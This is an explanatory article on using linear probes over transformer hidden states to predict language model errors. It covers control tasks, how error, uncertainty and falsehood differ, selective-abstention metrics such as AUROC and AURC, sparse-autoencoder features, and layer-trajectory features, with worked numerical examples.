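# Linear probes for predicting language model errors and locating where errors form

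## How a language model forms an answer, and what a linear probe reads

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network without changing the network. It takes numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, forms a weighted sum of them, and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a word is a noun, that a photograph contains a lion, or that a sentence is false. For language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often train probes to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. These models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a low-compute warning signal from inside the model would be useful. Some researchers hope the probe's weights might also show where the answer went wrong, because each weight belongs to a known place in the network.

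### From a question to four probabilities

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave language models very simple questions, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Four options follow (A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue, D. pink), and the prompt ends with "The correct answer is:". The model only has to give the right letter.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Every embedding in a model has the same length, which is 4,096 numbers in a typical model with seven billion parameters. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token throughout. Small models often have about 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Nearly all current language models use a layer design called the transformer.

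A transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes how much weight to give every earlier position and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. This is how the vector at the final colon can depend on the word "yellow". The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each entry in the longer list is called a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, associates the feed-forward blocks with transforming features and recalling facts, and the attention blocks with routing information.

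Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

state after layer 10 = state after layer 9 + attention output of layer 10 + MLP output of layer 10

The same rule applies to layer 9, layer 8 and every layer below, so the vector after any layer is the embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every block reads from it and writes to it, but the stream itself does no processing. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer.

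The sum is exact, but blocks rescale the vector before they use it (layer normalization), so the size of a contribution does not translate directly into influence on later layers. Some recent designs also drop the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which each block learns which earlier outputs to draw on. Methods built on the running sum therefore depend on the architecture, though the Llama and Qwen models in most of the probing literature do use the plain sum.

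To form its answer, the model uses only the final hidden state at the last token, the colon. It multiplies this state by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. In a multiple-choice setting, the researcher keeps the logits of the four answer letters and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Logits of 5, 3, 2 and 2 for A to D become probabilities of 81, 11, 4 and 4 percent, so the model's answer is A.

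Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the layers that select the answer letter by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They ran the same question twice, with "yellow" at A and then at B, and copied the state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, copying the state from a layer before the 24th did not change the predicted letter, but copying it from layer 24 did. Across the models they studied, the attention blocks of one to three layers accounted for most of the effect, and later layers mainly raised the probability of a letter already selected. The method needs questions that the model answers correctly in both versions, so the results describe only how correct answers form. Wrong answers may form in the same layers or in different ones.

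### Comparing directions

Much of the work on hidden states compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, usually with cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the vectors point in almost the same direction. Replacing the second vector with (−4, −3) gives −0.96, which means almost opposite directions, and replacing it with (−4, 3) gives 0, which means a right angle. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, which is convenient when one layer produces much longer vectors than another.

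In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random have a cosine of around 0.016 in size, so a value of −0.2, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, is far from what chance would give. Hidden states are not random directions, though, so chance is at best a rough guide. When a vector added to a running sum has a negative cosine with that sum, it cancels part of it. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have strongly opposed input and output weights, so they respond to a direction in the residual stream and write its negative. They took this as a hint that such neurons clear out information that earlier layers had stored.

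### The probe itself

Suppose a researcher has ten thousand multiple-choice questions with known answers. She runs the model once on each, stores the hidden state at the last token, and records a label: 1 if the model's answer was wrong, 0 if it was right. A linear probe for errors is then ordinary logistic regression on these pairs. It computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

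Here h₁ to hₙ are the entries of the hidden state, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of an error. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, leaving the language model frozen, to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for a wrong answer is −log p, which is 0.11 if the probe estimated a 90 percent chance of error and 2.30 if it estimated 10 percent. The penalty for a right answer is −log(1 − p).

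A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on a few thousand questions, can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers divide the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as how heavily to penalize large weights. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to compute the score they report. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses proportions of 65, 15 and 20 percent, with the same error rate in each set. Its probe has the logistic form above, but most of the inputs are cosines and similar summaries of the path through the layers.

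A probe's result can also depend on which token and which layers it reads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to identify the winning option in multiple-choice questions from hidden states at several tokens after the list of options. At the line break right after option D, probes could already identify the winner from the intermediate layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". When the researchers randomly reassigned the letters but kept the option texts in their old order, probes at the line break still found the winning text but not its new letter. Near the answer, probes could identify the letter from the late layers but not the position of the text. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later attaches a letter to it. A probe at the last token therefore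 reads the end of a computation whose decisive part may have happened several tokens earlier.

### Why researchers keep the probe simple

A probe doesn't have to be linear. A small neural network would usually score at least as well, but its score would be harder to interpret. A hidden state retains a lot of information about the input text, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost none of that information. In the extreme case, the probe computes the answer itself, so its accuracy measures the probe's ability rather than the language model's.

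They check this with a control task. In their main experiment, the real task was to label each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Training a language model would not lead it to encode these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

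| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than twenty points higher on random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity considerably, to 16.6, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorizes a lot, since it reaches 71 percent accuracy on random labels.

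The layer where a probe scores highest isn't necessarily the layer that best represents the property. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labeled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but with lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorizing easier, and this alone could explain that layer's small lead in accuracy.

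Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. An error probe could similarly rely on subject matter. If a model is bad at law and good at biology, a probe that only detects legal questions will predict errors quite well.

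Even a highly selective probe shows only that a hidden state contains information in an accessible form. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use that information. Some of what a hidden state contains is left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

### Where the method came from

The name and basic method of linear probing come from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell after almost every block, from 94 percent after the first to 31 percent after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones,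 but they can make it easier for a linear classifier to extract, and a linear probe measures how easy that is. In the same paper, probes on the random, untrained layers of a small network for handwritten digits brought the error down from 8 to 2 percent, so a probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the approach to 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a classifier on the hidden states from one layer, always testing on a topic absent from training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.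 Their classifier was a network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, so the worry about flexible probes applies to it. When they shuffled the labels, a check similar to a control task, accuracy on the training data dropped from 86.4 to 62.5 percent, which means that the classifier could not simply memorize its examples. However, most of the sentences came from templates, and a model's own mistakes are rarely as crude as the hydrogen example. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results closely, then trained and tested the same classifier on the two models' own answers to trivia questions. Average accuracy was only 55 to 60 percent. They had deliberately kept questions that the model got right about half the time, which makes the test hard, but a warning would also be most useful on those questions.

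Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passes 4,096 inputs through several hundred hidden units, and nobody can tell from its weights what it relies on. A linear probe with only a few inputs would be far easier to inspect. Can a few features predict when a model's answer is wrong? If so, do the weights on those features show where in the network the error formed?

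## Error, uncertainty and falsehood as different things to predict

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record, and researchers have trained probes on three kinds of label that are easy to confuse. An error label records whether the model's answer was wrong, an uncertainty label records whether the model was unsure, and a falsehood label records whether a statement is untrue. The three often coincide, because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, and a wrong answer is usually an untrue statement. But they differ often enough that a probe that predicts one very well can be useless for predicting another.

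### Where the labels come from

Error labels need an answer key. If the model answers in free text, the researcher also needs a matching rule or a second language model to decide whether the answer agrees with the key. Each label describes one model's answer to one question, so each model needs its own labels, even on the same questions.

Uncertainty can be labelled without an answer key. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). Ten answers of "Paris" give an entropy of 0, while four of "Naples", three of "Rome" and three of "Berlin" give 1.09. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether a question's entropy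 was high or low from the hidden state of a single answer, so that using the probe would not require generating ten. They argue that entropy should be easier to predict from a hidden state than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model alone, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

Falsehood labels describe sentences, so they don't depend on the model. Azaria and Mitchell's "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" is false whichever model reads it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that such labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for calling it true or false. They therefore add a third class, "neither", which they fill with sentences about invented places,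 such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two classes must label these sentences true or false, and it often does so with high confidence.

The same kind of probe can predict error, uncertainty or falsehood, depending only on the labels used to train it. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimation, trains one logistic regression on hidden states with correctness labels and another with labels for high and low entropy.

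### How the three come apart

A model can be wrong without being uncertain, as when it confidently asserts that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an example from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests several scores for detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Across the four models compared, scores based on the model's output reached 0.44 to 0.64, while linear probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as reading its hidden states.

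Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves rather than using the model's own, so their probe is closer to a falsehood probe than to an error probe. The failure of the output scores is still informative, because if a model has learned the misconception as fact, its output will reflect it, however carefully the output is measured. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on entropy labels also failed to separate right from wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues had found that entropy probes were useful for predicting correctness, but they tested them on general trivia, reading and biomedical questions, where errors and uncertainty coincide more often.

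Models can give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they are able to answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a different setting, for example after a message from a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers were now wrong, and between 10 and 40 percent of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated errors from correct answers. Noise alone does not explain these confident errors, because for Llama on trivia questions, they overlapped by 27 percent between two different prompts, compared with about 4 percent for randomly chosen errors.

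The opposite case is a lucky guess, which a model choosing at random among four options makes a quarter of the time. Simhi and colleagues also found many correct answers with low certainty, even where the model had the relevant knowledge. An uncertainty probe should flag a lucky guess, but an error probe that flags one has made a false positive. If the hidden state contains nothing that distinguishes lucky guesses from unlucky ones, no error probe can separate them, which limits the score it can reach.

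Falsehood and error do not always coincide. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", its statement is true but its answer is wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of truth probes, points out that a model can also be right to follow a false statement in its prompt, if its task is to report what the prompt contains.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared detecting a falsehood in the context with predicting an error in the answer. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an early result with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model they tried. Among the corrupted contexts, however, the same probe's score was about as good as chance at predicting whether the corruption would make the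 final answer wrong, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. They had trained the probe to detect the planted falsehood, so one trained on error labels might have predicted failure better. The models also gave correct answers only 23 to 31 percent of the time even in clean contexts, which left few cases where the planted value could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Uncertainty also differs from falsehood. A small model may be unsure of a true statement, such as that Mâcon is in France, and quite sure of a popular myth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to models in character, warns that such probes may track how plausible a statement sounds. The true version of most simple sentences is also the more plausible one, so a good test score doesn't show whether the probe has learned truth or plausibility.

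### Ranking answers and deciding when to abstain

The standard baseline for a probe is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the model gives to the answer it chooses. In the earlier example with probabilities of 81, 11, 4 and 4 percent, the MSP is 0.81, so the estimated chance of error is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Output entropy is a related score that applies the entropy formula to all four probabilities. It is 0.67 here, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 1.39 for four equally likely options. Both scores require almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway.

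Such a score is often used for selective abstention, where the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the score predicts errors well, it also lowers selective risk.

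Suppose a model answers five questions and a score ranks the answers by confidence. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. If the system keeps only the top answer, its error rate is 0. With the top two it is still 0, with three it is 1/3, with four 1/4, and with all five 2/5. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the mean of these error rates, about 0.197. Lower is better. A perfect ranking, with both wrong answers at the bottom, still gives 0.13, because the mean includes the error rates for keeping four and five answers. Ranking at random gives 0.4 on average, which is the model's overall error rate.

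AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. In the same ranking, three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and five of them are ordered correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The table shows what happens when one of the errors moves up the ranking one place at a time.

| Ranking, most confident first | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
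|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0.12 |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.67 | 0.297 | 0.20 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.24 |

Each step lowers AUROC by the same amount, but the last step raises AURC three times as much as the first. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticize AURC for weighting the most confident errors so heavily. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of questions instead of the number accepted, so each step raises it by the same amount. Whether AURC's extra weight is a flaw depends on the use, since someone who plans to accept only the safest tenth of answers has good reason to care about the most confident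 errors.

Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on the model's accuracy, since a model with few errors has a low AURC under almost any ranking. AURC values are therefore safest to compare between scores for the same model on the same questions. For such comparisons, where accuracy is equal, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that one score's curve lies above another's at every point in the AUROC plot exactly when it is better at every point in the risk-coverage plot. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still rank the two scores differently. Eusebi and colleagues multiply AURC by 100, so the 0.197 above would appear as 19.7 in their results.

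### Why calibration is not enough

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model that always reports 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its score doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

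Three of the five answers are right, so a score of 0.6 for every answer gives an ECE of 0. But that score is useless for abstention, because any threshold accepts either all five answers or none. If the three right answers instead score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95, the ranking is perfect and the AURC is 0.13, the lowest possible for these five answers. However, the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.6, so with all five answers in the top bin the ECE is 0.37.

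Recalibrating a score does not help with abstention if the answers stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the usual recalibration methods rarely change the ranking much, and that larger gains need a score with new information. The need for new information is the main reason to look inside the model. A probe can rank a confident error below a less confident correct answer, which no order-preserving adjustment of the MSP can do.

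A confidence score may rank questions better without lowering the expected calibration error (ECE). *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares confidence scores for small models. When one model answered only the 80 percent of questions it was most certain about, its accuracy was 53.7 percent with certainty measured by output entropy and 55.9 percent with a score based on the order of the options. Better features lowered the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, from 0.221 to 0.204, but did not lower the ECE.

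Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration. This is reasonable when a person reads the score as a probability, or when there are no labelled answers for choosing a threshold. But when the threshold for abstaining is tuned on labelled data, only the order of the scores matters. For this reason, Eusebi and colleagues use AURC as their main measure in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, and despite the title, their results are mostly evidence about ranking.

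### Do uncertainty and error have separate features?

If error and uncertainty are different, a model might represent them separately. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. They used half of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic subjects, to find features and the other half to check them.

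Their features come from sparse autoencoders. Single entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret, because each tends to play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the hidden state x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

z = f(A(x − c) + d), x̂ = Bz + c

Here f sets weak entries to zero, A and B are matrices, c and d are constant vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalizing active entries in z. Each entry of z is a feature and often responds to something a person can name. For Llama, the autoencoder at each layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, or about a million across all 32 layers.

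The researchers sorted the questions into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether it was confident or uncertain. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest output entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and dropped the middle half.

They then looked for features that were more active in one group than in another, using two tests. The first compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones, which isolates uncertainty because all the answers are correct. The second compared confident incorrect answers with confident correct ones, which isolates error at roughly equal confidence. Neither test used answers that were both uncertain and incorrect. They called features that passed only the first test "pure uncertainty", those that passed only the second "pure incorrectness", and those that passed both "confounded".

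| Feature group | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Keep their group if the cut is at the median (Llama / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7% / 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5% / 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 90.2% / 63.1% |

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues suppressed them by setting them to zero, calculating the resulting change in the reconstruction, and adding that change to the residual stream at the last token. Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama (at layer 31) and 8.7 in Gemma. Of the 160 Llama features tested, 63 could each be suppressed without harm. Suppressing these 63 together barely changed accuracy but lowered entropy by 0.38.

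Pure incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of 137 tested in Llama, 68 percent changed accuracy by near zero, and the average change was −0.03 points. The average change in Gemma was −0.01 points.

In Llama, 55 of the 102 confounded features passed a screen for features whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 55 on the held-out questions raised accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 percent and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing random features that had passed the same screen left both almost unchanged. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The paper calls these features detrimental, which is a strong word for a selected half of the group and a gain of one point. The fall in entropy may not be an improvement either, because the model has probably become badly overconfident. An entropy of 0.2 is roughly what a model has when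 it puts 95 percent on one option and 5 percent on another, but this model still gets 37 percent of its answers wrong. Suppressing features screened for lower entropy alone reduced accuracy by 10.8 points.

Confounded features were also the best predictors of a correct answer. A logistic regression on three of them, at layer 18 of Llama, reached an AUROC of 0.787. Accuracy rose from 62 to 81 percent when only questions with an estimated chance of a correct answer of at least 60 percent were kept, which was 53 percent of them. Offering the model "I don't know" as a fifth option raised accuracy only to 64 percent, with the model choosing that option for 9 percent of questions.

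It is impressive that three numbers from the middle of the network can do this, but output entropy does slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805. Its only disadvantage is that the model has to finish its computation first. Abstaining by entropy would probably give a similar gain, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. A perfect ranking would do far better than either, since by Rabanser and Papernot's bound a model that is right 62 percent of the time could reach 100 percent accuracy at 53 percent coverage. The three features belong to the group that tracks uncertainty as well as error. Pure incorrectness features would be the most valuable for catching confident mistakes, but they predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

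It is unclear whether pure incorrectness features are a real group. When the cutoff between confident and uncertain is set at the median, only 7.5 percent of Llama's keep their label, and most of the others become confounded. Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter cutoff selects the cleanest examples, and that these are inert. But they tested thousands of features at the 5 percent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some features in every group are probably there by chance. All their experiments use multiple-choice questions and models of eight or nine billion parameters, and other autoencoders might divide the same hidden states differently. Overall, there is strong evidence that uncertainty and error are distinct in behavior, but only weak evidence for a set of features devoted to error alone.

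### Position in the text and depth in the network

In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is a single letter, and the obvious place for a probe to read is the token just before it. In free text, the answer may sit in the middle of a long reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". They call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct. A language model finds these tokens in each reply.

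They trained linear error probes on four models and ten datasets, choosing the best layer for each token on validation data. These are the AUROC values for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on WinoBias (sentences that test for gender stereotypes) and on mathematics:

| Token that the probe reads | Trivia | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
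| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe by a few words can therefore matter more than many changes to its design, though the gain is sometimes smaller. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, probing at the exact answer gives 0.83, compared with 0.81 at the last token of the reply.

The first row shows that a probe can predict errors fairly well before the model starts its answer. The model can already be uncertain about the question at that point, but there is no error until it answers, so the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. If the model would answer "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next, the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for both, so a probe there cannot distinguish the two runs.

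Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes detected questions with more than ten different answers with AUROC values of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at detecting questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). These confident misconceptions seem to be harder to detect from the hidden states than scattered guessing, at least on trivia.

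An error can thus be located by its position in the text, such as the word "Hartford", or by its depth in the network, such as layer 18. Every hidden state has both, so the states form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Eusebi and colleagues read only the column at the last token of the prompt. Their weights can show at what depth signs of an error appear in that column. But the experiment with reassigned letters suggested that the model may settle on an option at an earlier token. A mistake made there cannot appear in the last token's column before the layer where attention brings it in.

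## Measuring how an answer builds up across layers

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reads the hidden state after a single layer. Eusebi and colleagues measure how the computation at the last token develops from layer to layer, because a model can reach almost the same final state by different routes. It may move steadily towards the answer or turn back halfway. The output probabilities depend only on the final state, so if wrong answers tend to take different routes from right ones, describing the route could help to catch errors that the MSP misses.

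### From layer updates to a path

The model processes each multiple-choice question once. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and at its last token the researchers record the vector that each MLP block adds to the residual stream. A model with 32 layers yields 32 of these layer updates, m₁ to m₃₂. Adding them up one at a time gives the running states:

s₁ = m₁, s₂ = m₁ + m₂, s₃ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃, and so on.

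The last running state is the endpoint, E, and the sequence from s₁ to E is the trajectory. The trajectory leaves out the token's embedding and everything the attention blocks add, so it differs from the sequence of hidden states, and E is not the vector from which the model computes its answer.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a model has three layers with updates (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 3). The running states are (2, 0), (1, 1) and the endpoint, (1, 4). The updates have lengths 2, 1.41 and 3, so the whole path is 6.41 long, while the straight line from the origin to the endpoint is 4.12 long.

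### Eleven numbers for each layer

At every layer, Eusebi and colleagues compute eleven numbers, which they call features and sort into four groups. In the formulas, l is the layer, ‖m‖ is the length of m, and T is the length of the whole path. The last three columns give the values for the example.

| Group | Feature | Formula | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Relative update magnitude | ‖mₗ‖ / average update length | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
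| Depth | Cumulative path fraction | (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖mₗ‖) / T | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Local direction | Consecutive cosine | cos(mₗ₋₁, mₗ) | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Local direction | Curvature | 1 − cos(mₗ₋₁, mₗ) | 0 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Local direction | Update-state alignment | cos(mₗ, sₗ₋₁) | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Endpoint | Direction to final | cos(sₗ, E) | 0.24 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Endpoint | Update to final | cos(mₗ, E) | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
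| Endpoint | Signed final support | (mₗ · E) / (‖mₗ‖ ‖E‖) | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Endpoint | Contradictory support | max(0, −signed final support) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endpoint | Orthogonal mass fraction | √(1 − cos²(mₗ, E)) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency | Cumulative coherence | ‖sₗ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖mₗ‖) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The first layer has no earlier update to compare with, so the researchers set its consecutive cosine to 1 and its curvature and update-state alignment to 0.

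The depth features describe how the model's updates are distributed across layers. The third update is 40 percent longer than the average, and the first two layers together cover 53 percent of the path. But a long update does not necessarily have a large effect. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so an update of the same length changes its direction less in a late layer than in an early one. They therefore divide each update's length by the length of the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Relative update magnitude compares MLP updates only with one another, so an update can be exceptionally long by this measure and still barely change the direction of the residual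 stream.

The local features measure how the path changes direction. Consecutive cosine is the cosine between an update and the one before it. Curvature expresses the same comparison on a scale from 0 for no change of direction to 2 for a complete reversal. Update-state alignment is the cosine between an update and the sum of all earlier updates. It is positive when the update reinforces that sum and negative when it cancels part of it. The two cosines are always equal in layer 2, because the only earlier update is the first one.

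The endpoint features compare each layer with the end of the path. *Direction to final* measures how closely the running state points towards the endpoint, and *update to final* measures the same for a single update. *Contradictory support* is above zero only if the update points away from the endpoint. *Orthogonal mass fraction* is the length of the part of the update at a right angle to the endpoint's direction, divided by the update's full length. The second update has 0.51 of its length along that direction and 0.86 across it. The squares of these fractions, rather than the fractions themselves, add up to 1 because the two parts are at right angles.

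Cumulative coherence is the distance from the origin divided by the length of the path so far. It ends at 4.12/6.41, or 0.64, because the detour in layer 2 lengthens the path.

A straight trajectory could reach the same endpoint with the updates (0.25, 1), (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 2). Apart from the values fixed by convention in the first layer, every cosine would be 1. Curvature, contradictory support and orthogonal mass fraction would be 0, and cumulative coherence would be 1 throughout. Only the depth features would vary, because the last update is twice as long as the others. A probe given only E could not distinguish this path from the crooked one. A probe that uses the path features has to learn from labelled examples whether a bend makes an error more or less likely, because the formulas do not imply that straight paths lead to right answers.

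All eleven features stay the same if every update becomes, say, ten times longer. Eusebi and colleagues chose them partly because this makes it easier to compare models whose vectors differ in size.

### Contradicting the state and opposing the endpoint

The second update in the example has a cosine of −0.71 with the running state but 0.51 with the endpoint. It cancels half of what the first layer wrote and adds a component in a new direction, which is the direction in which the path ends. An update that opposes the running state in this way can be a useful correction. An update can also align with the running state but point away from the endpoint. With updates (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−3, 0), the endpoint is (−1, 0), so the second update has a cosine of 1 with the running state and −1 with the endpoint.

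Whether an update supports the endpoint also depends on what later layers do. If the third update in the main example changes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) and the first two stay the same, the endpoint moves to (4, 1). Direction to final at layer 1 then rises from 0.24 to 0.97, although layer 1's update is the same. The second update's cosine with the endpoint falls from 0.51 to −0.51, so its contradictory support rises from 0 to 0.51.

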